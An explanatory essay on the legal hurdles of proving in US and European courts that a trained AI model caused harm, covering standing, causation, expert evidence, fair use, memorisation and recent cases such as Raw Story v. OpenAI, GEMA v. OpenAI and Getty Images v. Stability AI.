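# Why It Is Hard to Prove in Court That a Trained AI Model Caused Harm

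## What a plaintiff must prove, and what a trained model leaves to prove it with

In the United States, people who believe an AI system has harmed them mostly sue under laws that predate such systems. Authors, musicians, artists and news publishers bring copyright claims against the companies that trained AI models on their work. Bruni's *Training on Trial* reports nearly one hundred active US copyright suits in spring 2026 over generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Other plaintiffs say a system's output or action injured someone, for example when a person dies after long conversations with a chatbot.

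A plaintiff must show a real injury and connect it to the defendant's model, using evidence that a court will admit. The connection is usually the difficult part. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which determine what the model generates. Nobody can look up in the weights which book or web page led to a given sentence.

### The stages of a lawsuit

Suppose a novelist suspects that a company trained a chatbot on her book without permission. She begins by filing a complaint, which sets out what happened, which law the company broke and what she wants from the court. She doesn't need proof yet. The company will probably move to dismiss the complaint. The judge then assumes that her factual allegations are true and decides whether they make a plausible claim, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). A bare assertion that the company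 "trained on everything" may fail. If she can attach a chatbot reply that repeats a page of her novel, the judge can infer copying much more easily.

A complaint that survives leads to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data. This stage is very important for the novelist because nearly all the evidence is on the company's servers. Discovery covers only records that exist. Federal rules further limit it to material that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case, so the parties can spend months arguing over how much of a training set, or how many stored conversations, the company must produce.

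Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge reads the evidence in the light most favourable to the party resisting the motion and grants it only if there is no real dispute about the facts that matter. Allegations are no longer enough. Since *Celotex v. Catrett* (1986), a defendant has only had to point out that the plaintiff has no evidence on something she would have to prove at trial, rather than disprove her claim.

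If the case reaches trial, a jury, or sometimes a judge alone, settles the disputed facts. In a civil case, whoever carries the burden of proof on a point must usually show that it is more likely true than not, and loses on that point if the evidence is evenly balanced. The plaintiff carries the burden for each element of her claim, and the defendant carries it for its defences. The novelist must therefore prove that she owns the copyright and that the company copied protected parts of the book.

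### Standing

A federal court cannot decide any of these questions unless the plaintiff has standing. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies", and judges have drawn a three-part test from those words. A plaintiff must show that she has an injury that is concrete, particular to her, and actual or imminent, that the defendant likely caused it, and that a court ruling would likely redress it. The leading recent statement of this test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

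The case concerned an alert that TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold to businesses. It flagged customers whose names matched a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a Nissan because of such an alert, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. During the period at issue, TransUnion had sent credit reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's internal files. A jury awarded damages to all 8,185, more than $60 million in total, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

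By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the 6,332 had no standing to seek damages. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared them to a person defamed in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The majority assumed that TransUnion had broken the statute in handling every file, but a breach of the law counts as an injury only if it causes a harm close to one that American courts have traditionally recognised. Physical injury and lost money qualify easily, and damage to reputation or the disclosure of private information can also qualify. A substantial and imminent risk of future harm may support a request for an injunction, a court order to prevent the harm, but the majority was not willing to allow damages for the risk alone.

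Under the opinion, a plaintiff also needs standing for each claim and each remedy separately. She must support it "with the manner and degree of evidence required at the successive stages", so an allegation that was enough to survive a motion to dismiss will not be enough at trial. A family that has lost a relative has an obvious concrete injury, but a writer whose work is in a private training set has to persuade a judge that her position differs from that of the person in the unsent letter. Article III does not bind state courts, which apply their own rules on who may sue.

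### Cause, in four senses

Standing requires only a likely link between the defendant and the injury. To win a personal injury claim, a plaintiff must also show that the defendant's conduct was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. If a man hurts himself after following a chatbot's instructions, but he had already settled on the same plan from another source and the reply changed nothing, the reply was not a but-for cause. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently, so the plaintiff has to argue it from whatever evidence survives.

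An injury usually has many but-for causes, and the law does not attach liability to all of them. The shop that sold the man his laptop may be a but-for cause. Proximate cause limits liability to causes that are close and foreseeable enough to justify it. Much of the argument in AI cases is about proximate cause, because a human decision often comes between the model's output and the injury, and the defendant will argue that this decision broke the chain of causation.

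In cases about drugs and chemicals, lawyers also distinguish between general causation, which is whether a substance can cause this kind of harm in anyone, and specific causation, which is whether it caused this plaintiff's harm. *Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues) explains that plaintiffs must prove both, although the available science consists of studies of groups. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) says that epidemiology focuses on whether an agent can cause disease and does not determine whether it did so in a particular individual.

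Some courts have used the risk across a group to judge whether an exposure probably caused one person's illness. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 unexposed people develop a disease, and 25 in every 10,000 exposed people do. The exposure accounts for 15 of those 25 cases, so there is a 60 per cent chance that it caused the illness of an exposed patient picked at random. In general, the share of cases due to the exposure is (R − 1)/R, where R is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. This share exceeds one half when R exceeds 2, which is why a doubling of risk can seem to meet the "more likely than not" standard. The calculation holds only if the study measured a true causal effect and the plaintiff resembles the average person in it. Both conditions are hard to meet with a chatbot because, unlike a pill with a fixed composition and dose, it gives each user different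 text, and the developer may replace the model before a study is finished.

### Getting an expert heard

A jury cannot judge any of this without help, so both sides hire experts, and the judge decides under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence whether the jury may hear them. The side offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. An amendment added the words "more likely than not" on 1 December 2023. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the reporter of the committee that drafted the change, explains that many judges had been leaving gaps in an expert's data or reasoning for the jury to weigh, when the rule made them grounds for exclusion. In its official note, the committee also advises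 judges hearing forensic experts to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

The test behind the rule comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which plaintiffs claimed that the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in a manual written for federal judges, lists the five factors that the Supreme Court gave trial judges in that case:

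- whether anyone has tested the technique, or could;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards control its use;
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

The list is flexible, and no single factor is decisive. Still, excluding expert testimony can end a case before trial, as it did for the Bendectin plaintiffs. When their case returned to the appeals court, the judges found that the experts had done their research on general causation solely for the litigation, without peer review, and had not explained their methods. The court excluded the testimony. The plaintiffs had no other proof of causation, so they lost at summary judgment, without a jury trial.

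Computer scientists face the same scrutiny as doctors. The official notes to Rule 702 in the U.S. Code (2023) state that, after *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the judge's role as gatekeeper covers all expert testimony, scientific or not. This is a problem for an expert who wants to testify about where a model's output came from, because the method may be only a year old and its error rates may have been measured on a different model or not at all. But a method's novelty does not by itself rule out the testimony. The National Academies chapter notes that good work may be too new to have been published, and that nobody can be expected to research the cause of one person's injury before it happens.

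### Fair use and the missing evidence

Copyright plaintiffs also face the defence of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Section 107 of the Copyright Act directs courts to weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copied work; how much of the work the defendant used; and the effect on the work's market or value. Under the first factor, judges give weight to whether the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose or adds something new.

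Because fair use is a defence, the defendant carries the burden, and the Supreme Court said in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that this includes producing favourable evidence about markets. The novelist would still be unwise to file no evidence of her own. Once the company offers evidence that her sales did not suffer, the judge at summary judgment will look for evidence to the contrary, and if she has filed none, there is no dispute left to try. Bruni describes a judge who thought one theory of market harm might well win in a future case but rejected it in the case before him for lack of evidence. She also argues that AI training has weakened a connection between the fair use factors. Transformative uses used to serve a different market from the original more often than not, but a model can be transformative and still produce substitutes for the works it was trained on, so evidence of actual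 market effects now matters more.

### From data to weights

That evidence is hard to find partly because of how developers build a model. They gather text from many sources, clean it and merge it. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025) describes how engineers divide their data into a training set, a validation set for tuning the model and a test set for the final check. It also warns judges that the origin of the data is not always known or documented the way lawyers expect from a chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence.

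For a language model, software next cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights start out as random numbers. The training program takes a batch of text, uses the current weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token, and compares the result with the token that actually follows. It then works out, for every weight, which small change would have made the right token more probable, and makes that change. In its simplest form the rule is:

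new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Each finished weight is therefore its random starting value plus all the small changes made to it.

That sum is why the weights contain no index of sources. The novelist's book made tiny changes to billions of numbers, and every other text changed the same numbers. Someone who knows only that a column of figures adds up to 4,812 cannot recover the figures. Separating the changes in a model is even harder, because the size of each change depended on the weights at that moment, and so on all the text processed earlier. Further training, for example to make the model follow instructions, alters the same numbers again. A developer can keep a separate record of which documents went in and when, but that record would show only that the company used the book, not how much the book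 contributed to a particular reply. The direct way to find out would be to train the model again without the book and compare the results, which is extremely expensive for a large model.

Memorised text is an important exception. A model may memorise a passage, particularly one that occurs many times in the training data, and later reproduce it almost word for word. The output is then itself strong evidence of copying.

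### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model may not reproduce a passage on demand, even one it has memorised. To write a chatbot's reply, the model calculates probabilities for the next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and the process repeats. One unusual draw near the start can change the rest of the reply.

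Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90 per cent. The chance that it produces the whole passage is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 1 in 200. A plaintiff who tried the prompt 100 times would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of seeing the passage at least once. A failure by either her or the company to reproduce it would therefore prove little.

Operators can switch the random draw off, but small rounding differences between computing runs may still change which option the model picks when the top options are nearly tied. The reply also depends on things the user may not see, such as the operator's hidden instructions and stored details from earlier conversations. It depends on the version of the model too, and Baker and Hobart point out that for many AI applications the algorithm in use today will differ from tomorrow's. An injured user who types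 the same question six months later may be using a different system. The best evidence of what the original system produced is a log of the inputs and outputs stored at the time.

The table sets each thing that a court may require against the feature of trained models that gets in the way.

| Legal element | What makes it hard to prove |
|---|---|
| Standing: concrete injury | A work can sit in a private training set without ever appearing in an output that anyone sees. |
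| Copying of a work | The weights contain no list of works, and the developer holds whatever records exist. |
| But-for cause | All training data adjusts the same weights, so removing one work's influence means training again. |
| Proximate cause | Choices by users and operators often come between an output and an injury. |
| General causation | Users receive different outputs from changing versions, so researchers have no fixed "dose" to study. |
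| Specific causation | The same prompt can give a different reply, so a later test may not show what the user saw. |
| Reliable expert method (Rule 702) | Methods are new, and an error rate measured on one model may not hold for another. |
| Market harm (fourth fair-use factor) | An output can compete with a work without copying it, and a lost sale carries no trace of its cause. |

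## Raw Story v. OpenAI: is being copied into a training set an injury?

In February 2024 Raw Story Media and AlterNet Media, two American online news publishers, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They alleged that the company had removed the titles and authors' names from thousands of their articles before using them for training. The two sides argued for almost three years about whether this had injured the publishers. A trial judge in New York held that it had not. On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set her ruling aside by two votes to one.

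### A claim about bylines

Lawyers call the missing details copyright management information, which includes a work's title, author, owner, terms of use and other identifying information that accompanies copies of it. Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids anyone to intentionally remove this information without permission if they have reason to know that doing so will help or hide an infringement. According to Skadden's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI Training Cases* (2024), Congress wanted the information to stay attached partly so that owners could track the use of their works and sell licences.

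Crouch (2024) points out in *Raw Story v. OpenAI* that the publishers did not sue for copyright infringement itself. An owner must normally register an American work with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and many news sites don't register every article. Courts have generally let section 1202 claims go ahead without registration. The statute also lets a plaintiff ask for between $2,500 and $25,000 per violation instead of proving a loss, so a successful claim over 1,000 articles would be worth at least $2.5 million.

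But the choice of claim made standing harder to show. While courts have long treated unauthorised copying as a wrong in itself, it was much less clear that a byline missing from a file on OpenAI's own computers had harmed anyone.

The publishers' evidence was also indirect. Together they had published more than 400,000 articles and columns, according to Judge Colleen McMahon's 2024 order in the Southern District of New York, but they had no access to the training sets and relied on approximations of them. They alleged that ChatGPT was likely to reproduce passages from their work verbatim or nearly verbatim, but they identified no reply in which it had done so.

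### McMahon and the unsent letter

McMahon dismissed the case on 7 November 2024. She applied *TransUnion*, in which the Supreme Court held that people had no standing to seek damages over false alerts in credit files that never left the company. A training set is also an internal file. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now* quotes her conclusion that removing the information "absent dissemination" had no "historical or common-law analogue". In her view, the publishers had alleged a breach of the statute but no adverse effect from it.

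The publishers had compared their alleged injury to interference with property. Judge McMahon replied that section 1202 protects the information attached to a work and does not give the owner control over copying. She thought their real complaint was that OpenAI had used their articles without paying, a complaint they would have had even if every byline had stayed in place.

The publishers had also asked for an injunction requiring OpenAI to remove their articles. To get it, they had to show a substantial risk of future harm. McMahon found the risk too speculative because ChatGPT drew on so much text that it seemed unlikely to reproduce any particular one of their articles. She refused them permission to file a new complaint, but let them ask again if they attached a draft and explained why it would not also fail.

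Her comparison with the credit files has a weakness. A false terrorist alert damages its subject's reputation only if someone reads it, such as a car dealer who then turns the customer away. But a company can get the full benefit of copying an article by training on it, without showing it to anyone.

### Rakoff and the property owner

In February 2025, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court took the publishers' side of this argument in *The Intercept v. OpenAI*. The Intercept, another online news organisation, made a nearly identical claim but gave more detail about how the bylines had disappeared.

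A web page's code mixes the article with menus, advertisements and links. Developers who want only the article run a text extractor, a program that finds the main text and saves it separately. Rakoff's opinion, available from FindLaw, describes The Intercept's allegation that OpenAI used two extractors, Dragnet and Newspaper, to build its WebText training sets. Only Newspaper can pick out the author and title, and OpenAI allegedly chose not to use that feature because it wanted both programs' results to match, which would mean it removed authors and titles deliberately.

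The Intercept could describe all this without seeing OpenAI's servers because OpenAI had named both programs in its 2019 paper on GPT-2, an early language model. The Intercept had less evidence about later models, so it alleged "on information and belief" that OpenAI had kept using the same or similar methods. Plaintiffs use that phrase for things they have grounds to suspect but cannot yet prove.

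On standing, Rakoff reasoned from property and copyright. A landowner can sue a trespasser who crosses her field and leaves no mark, because the trespasser has violated her right to keep people out. Copyright has worked similarly since 1790, when the first federal copyright statute let owners recover money without showing a loss, as Justice Thomas noted in his *TransUnion* dissent. Rakoff accepted that the DMCA right was fairly new, but wrote that it protected "the same incentives to create that justify traditional copyright" (quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc*, 2025). He found that the harm was the same kind that copyright suits had long recognised.

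This argument also has a gap, because someone can remove copyright information without copying anything, for example by buying a newspaper and cutting out the bylines. If a shared purpose is enough to make that an injury, Congress could make almost any new right enforceable in federal court by linking it to an old one, which *TransUnion* was meant to prevent.

Other judges still found Rakoff's result more persuasive than McMahon's. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York held that another group of news publishers had standing to bring their DMCA claims against OpenAI, though not all of those claims survived. Under section 1202(b)(1), which covers removal, he let the Daily News plaintiffs and the Center for Investigative Reporting proceed with their claims against OpenAI, but not *The New York Times*.

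By then the courts had grouped the OpenAI copyright suits before Stein for pretrial proceedings. Raw Story and AlterNet asked him to reopen their case, arguing that every other set of plaintiffs in the group had survived a challenge to their standing to bring such claims. He refused in June 2025 because, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re* (2025), a conflict between two rulings was not the "extraordinary circumstance" that the rules require for reopening a final order. The publishers appealed the next month.

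### The outputs that only OpenAI holds

McMahon's ruling had also left the publishers with a practical problem. To show dissemination, they needed a ChatGPT reply to some user that contained their work. OpenAI has the records of ChatGPT's replies to its users, while a publisher sees only the replies to its own prompts. Plaintiffs normally obtain such records through discovery, but a plaintiff whose complaint fails for lack of standing does not reach discovery.

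They could have typed prompts into ChatGPT and waited for a match. A failure would have meant little, because replies vary at random and OpenAI has added a filter that blocks the reproduction of protected text. If they had found a match, OpenAI could have objected that only the publisher's own lawyer had received the passage. Plaintiffs who got past the standing stage were in a much better position. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give newspapers and authors in the joint litigation 88 million output logs from before the filter.

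Raw Story and AlterNet therefore included a fallback request in their appeal to the Second Circuit. *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, a page on the AI copyright lawsuit tracker Chat GPT Is Eating the World, lists the appeal's two questions. The publishers asked whether they had alleged a harm close enough to a historically recognised injury and, if not, whether they were entitled to jurisdictional discovery into OpenAI's dissemination of their articles. Jurisdictional discovery is a limited exchange of evidence on whether the court has the power to hear the case, and it can take place before the court rules on that question.

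Three judges heard the appeal on 18 March 2026. *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* (Keller, 2026) reports that one judge expressed surprise that OpenAI's lawyer could not explain whether the company's system had duplicated the articles while allegedly removing the information. This question turned out to be very important, and the publishers, who had never seen the system, could hardly have been expected to know more than OpenAI's lawyer at the start of the case.

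### The Second Circuit's ruling

Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, reports that Judge Richard Wesley, writing for the majority, found standing because the publishers had plausibly alleged that removing the information involved making unauthorised copies of their articles. On the publishers' account, an extractor produces a new copy of the article without the byline, rather than deleting the byline from an existing page. Copying without permission is a traditional form of copyright infringement, and it is complete as soon as the copy exists, whether or not anyone reads it. The majority could therefore find an injury without any evidence of an output.

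Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented. By Faisal's account, he argued that leaving the bylines and titles in place would not have spared the publishers any of the harm they alleged. If OpenAI had set its extractor to keep every author and title, it would not have violated section 1202, but it would still have copied the articles and trained on them without paying. On this view, the publishers' injury came from the copying, so the section 1202 violation did not cause it.

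This is a strong objection, and it resembles McMahon's point about what the publishers really wanted. It would be hard to answer if standing required the removal of the bylines to be a but-for cause of the harm. The majority's position is easier to defend if the relevant conduct is the whole act of running the extractor, since that act allegedly produced both the copy and the omission. Standing then depends on whether the same act did produce both, and the publishers will need evidence of that by trial. If the records showed that OpenAI had deleted bylines from files it already held, without making new copies, the majority's reasoning would not fit the facts.

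The court did not order jurisdictional discovery, because the publishers had requested it only in case they lost on the first question. The ruling, as quoted in Raw Story (2026), sends the case back to the trial court "with directions to grant leave to amend the complaint". If the new complaint survives, the publishers can seek OpenAI's records through ordinary discovery.

The majority left "for another day" whether stripping copyright information is an injury even when nobody makes a new copy, so the appeals court has not yet ruled on the broader version of the property argument, which Rakoff accepted. The majority also did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The publishers must still show that their own articles were in the training sets and that OpenAI removed the information intentionally.

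The plaintiffs must also prove two kinds of knowledge. According to McMahon's order (copy hosted by Law360), under the Second Circuit's reading of the statute, a defendant must have known that the copyright information had been removed without permission. The defendant must also have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would help or conceal an infringement. OpenAI will probably answer that it dropped the bylines to keep its data uniform. It could add that if training is fair use, there was no infringement to conceal.

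### The programmers who found their own code

A group of anonymous programmers had faced the same problem in California, and they responded by giving the court examples of the AI's output. In *Doe v. GitHub*, they sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot, an AI tool that writes code. Its developers had trained it on public code stored on GitHub. Much of that code is free to reuse if any copy includes the author's name and copyright notice. The programmers said that Copilot sometimes reproduced code without the name and notice.

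At first the programmers had no example of Copilot reproducing their own code. In 2023 Judge Jon Tigar held that they lacked standing to seek damages, but could seek an injunction because of the risk that Copilot would reproduce their licensed code in future. His next order, from the Northern District of California (2024), records that they then added a fifth programmer to the case, along with examples in which Copilot had produced code very close to what some of the programmers had written.

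The examples solved one problem but created another, because Tigar read section 1202(b) as covering only identical copies and found that the programmers had not plausibly alleged any. He dismissed the DMCA claims for a second time in June 2024, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reports, though claims for breach of contract survived. That requirement is hard to meet with a language model's output. Copilot predicts a likely continuation of what the user has typed, so it may change a variable name or drop a comment while keeping the rest.

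The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. It found that the programmers had standing, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but that their claim failed under the statute. *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026) explains that the statute forbids removing or altering copyright information, which requires an existing copy that contains it. By the programmers' own account, Copilot writes new code that never contained a notice. The court rejected the claim even though they had described some of the results as "essentially verbatim".

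CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges that, even after the decision, similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the information. CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting the defendants. A plaintiff will also need other facts, such as a description of the software that removed the information.

The programmers tried to supply that link by arguing that the removal had happened earlier, when the defendants prepared the training data. This is essentially the theory that succeeded in *Raw Story*. The Ninth Circuit refused to consider it because the programmers had raised it too late. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the judges found that they had not given sufficient notice of a theory about AI inputs. The two appeals courts therefore do not contradict each other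 on this theory. For now, a plaintiff with a DMCA claim seems better off describing how a company built its training set than collecting suspicious outputs, even though outputs are easier to obtain.

### A risk that has not yet caused a loss

The Second Circuit's reasoning helps people who own what the company copied much more than people who only face a risk of harm. Suppose a clinic's records end up in a training set, and a patient learns that a chatbot might repeat her diagnosis. She has no copyright in the facts of her illness, so she can't say that copying them was a traditional wrong against her as an author. The closest traditional wrong is the disclosure of private information, but nobody has yet received hers. Her position is close to that of the people in TransUnion's internal files.

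Under *TransUnion* she could at most seek an injunction, although the majority left open whether distress at knowing about a risk might count as a separate injury. She also cannot gain standing by spending money to guard against a harm that is not "certainly impending", as the Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013).

Much then depends on how a judge estimates the risk. McMahon thought it remote that ChatGPT would reproduce the publishers' articles, while the Ninth Circuit thought the risk to the programmers substantial. The programmers had examples to show, which accounts for some of the difference. The number of replies matters too. If each reply has a probability p of containing the passage, and the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of N replies contains it is:

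1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is one in 100 million. The chance is then about 10 per cent after 10 million replies and above 99.99 per cent after a billion. A risk that is negligible in one conversation can be close to a certainty for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Because real prompts are not random, the true figure depends on what people ask about and how firmly the model has memorised the passage. Only the company has good data on either, so a plaintiff who has to estimate the risk before discovery can only guess.

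A patient who lacks standing in federal court may be able to bring a privacy claim in state court, where Article III does not apply. Raw Story and AlterNet did not have that option, because Congress directed section 1202 claims to the federal courts.

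## GEMA v. OpenAI and Getty Images v. Stability AI: proving that a work was used and kept

A publisher with standing still has to prove that the developer trained on its work. For some claims, it must also prove that the model kept the work, meaning that someone could reproduce the text or image from the weights. A developer can train a model on a book without the model memorising any of it, so evidence of training does not always show that the model kept the work.

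In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart and reached opposite conclusions on whether a model was itself a copy of works used to train it. The claimants had brought very different evidence.

### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, a German collecting society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT short questions about a song's lyrics, its author, its chorus, and then its first and second verses.

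The published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), reports that the lawyers used GPT-4 and customised chatbots based on GPT-4o. They switched off web search in the customised chatbots so that ChatGPT could not look the lyrics up. The replies matched the originals in some places and differed in others. The lawyers kept screenshots, which mattered because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its German chatbot service in April 2025, five months before the hearing.

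OpenAI did not dispute that the nine lyrics were in its training data, but it denied that its models had kept them. It argued that the weights reflect patterns learned from all the training data together, and that nobody could identify a set of weights that embodied a particular song. It also argued that nearly all the models' replies were inventions rather than copies, because they contained errors.

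GEMA blamed the errors on the random draw that picks each token. It argued that when a model has memorised a passage, the correct tokens often have probabilities close to 100 per cent, so most of the passage comes out despite the randomness. GEMA also asked the court to accept a form of proof that German law allows when events follow a typical pattern. It argued that if lyrics go into a system during training and later come out, a judge should presume that the system stored them, especially since everything in between happens on the developer's computers. OpenAI replied that experience did not support that presumption.

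The court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to the editors' headnotes to the judgment, the court could establish that a model had memorised a work by comparing the original with the model's output from a simple prompt. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) adds that the length and complexity of the lyrics ruled out coincidence. The court also held that memorisation is a reproduction under German copyright law, even when training has broken the text into parameters and nobody can isolate a separate record of it.

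OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but held that it does not cover copies that remain in the model after training. It ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement or face a fine of up to €250,000 per breach, to disclose the extent of the copying and the revenue from it, and to pay damages. The court rejected only GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

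German judges must be convinced that a fact is true, which is formally a stricter standard than the American "more likely than not". But GEMA had an easier task than many future plaintiffs will, because it didn't need to prove that OpenAI had used the lyrics. If a developer denied ever having the work, the plaintiff would have to use the same kind of screenshots to prove both that the developer used the work and that the model retained it.

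### A model trained somewhere else

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the British company Stability AI in 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, alleging that Stability had used millions of its photographs. Getty had good evidence that its work had been used. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the judge noted evidence that Getty's works had gone into the training, probably in the United States, and referred to internal messages in which people at Stability discussed how common Getty's watermarks were. A model would be unlikely to produce Getty's watermark if it had never processed Getty's pictures.

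A British copyright owner can sue over copying done in the UK, but Getty had to accept that it had no evidence of training there, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. Getty abandoned the training claim very late. In a follow-up ruling on 16 December 2025, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith recorded that the parties had fought the claim up to closing submissions, "at vast expense" and after substantial cross-examination. Getty's lawyers had written that it abandoned the claim in light of the oral evidence.

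No test on the model could have helped Getty prove where the training took place, because the same training run produces the same kind of weights whether the computers are in Virginia or in London. Evidence of location has to come from server records, contracts and witnesses, nearly all of which the developer controls.

Smith had the order state that Getty had abandoned the claim, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided it. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls this a remarkable outcome for the case people had expected to define the law on AI training. It concludes that companies can train models abroad beyond the reach of UK copyright.

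Getty was left with a claim for secondary infringement. UK law forbids importing an article that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". The legal publisher Chambers explains that an article made abroad can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the downloadable weights were such an article.

In her main judgment on 4 November 2025, Smith accepted most steps of Getty's argument. She agreed that an article can be intangible, that making the weights available for download in the UK, followed by actual downloads, amounted to importation, and that Stability would have had the necessary knowledge. Getty lost because the model did not count as a copy. Smith held that a model is not an infringing copy if it has never stored or reproduced a protected work, as Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright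 case* reports, and Getty had acknowledged that the weights do not store its images.

The two judgments conflict partly over what weights are, because the Munich court was willing to call scattered parameters a copy. But the courts also had different facts before them: GEMA had shown that the model could output lyrics, while Getty had conceded that the model did not store its pictures. A claimant who could make an image model produce a near-copy of one of her photographs would present the London court with different facts from Getty's.

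### The appeals, and a second case in Munich

Neither judgment is final. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she called a novel question of law on which reasonable lawyers could differ. She refused Stability permission to appeal against her finding that some watermarked images infringed Getty's trade marks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty is taking its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Getty cannot revive its abandoned training claim in that appeal.

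The OpenAI case is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The EU's highest court may also influence the result. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that, in a case about Google's Gemini chatbot, an adviser to that court suggested Google could be liable for replies that infringe copyright.

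GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, when the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno's use of them in training was again undisputed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, according to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter. These formats discard some detail of a picture or recording, yet people still regard the compressed file as a copy.

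The Suno ruling also addresses the location of training, the problem that defeated Getty's main claim. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes it as the first European decision to hold that training done entirely outside the EU can create liability under German copyright law. The judges examined American fair use law and still found infringement. If other European courts follow, claimants will have less need to prove where a model was trained, but they will still have to prove that the developer used their work.

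### Membership inference

A plaintiff may have to prove use with neither access to the training set nor a recognisable passage in any output. Her expert might then propose membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied models that sort records into categories. They trained a second model to distinguish the first model's predictions on its training records from its predictions on other records. Models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon were vulnerable, including in tests on hospital discharge data, where being in the dataset is itself sensitive.

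With a language model, a simple version of the test has four steps:

1. The expert feeds the model a passage from the plaintiff's novel and records the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next.
2. She converts the probabilities into a loss, the average of −ln(probability). If every token gets a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. If every token gets 0.9, it is about 0.11.
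3. She calculates the loss for a comparison set of texts that the developer did not train on.
4. If the novel's loss is lower than nearly all of theirs, she concludes that the novel was probably in the training data.

A low loss on a text can suggest that the model was trained on it, because training lowers the loss on the training text. But the loss can also be low because the text is easy to predict for other reasons. A romance may be full of stock phrases, or thousands of web pages may quote a classic, even if the developer never had the book itself.

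The strength of this evidence depends on the test's false positive rate, the share of unused works that it would wrongly flag. Suppose the expert sets her threshold so that only 5 per cent of the comparison texts fall below it. She can tell a court that the false positive rate is 5 per cent only if the novel is like those texts in every relevant way, except that the model may have been trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that she cannot establish this for a large model. She would need to know what result the test would give if the developer had not used the novel. Outsiders don't know exactly what is in the training set, and retraining a large model without the novel would cost far too much.

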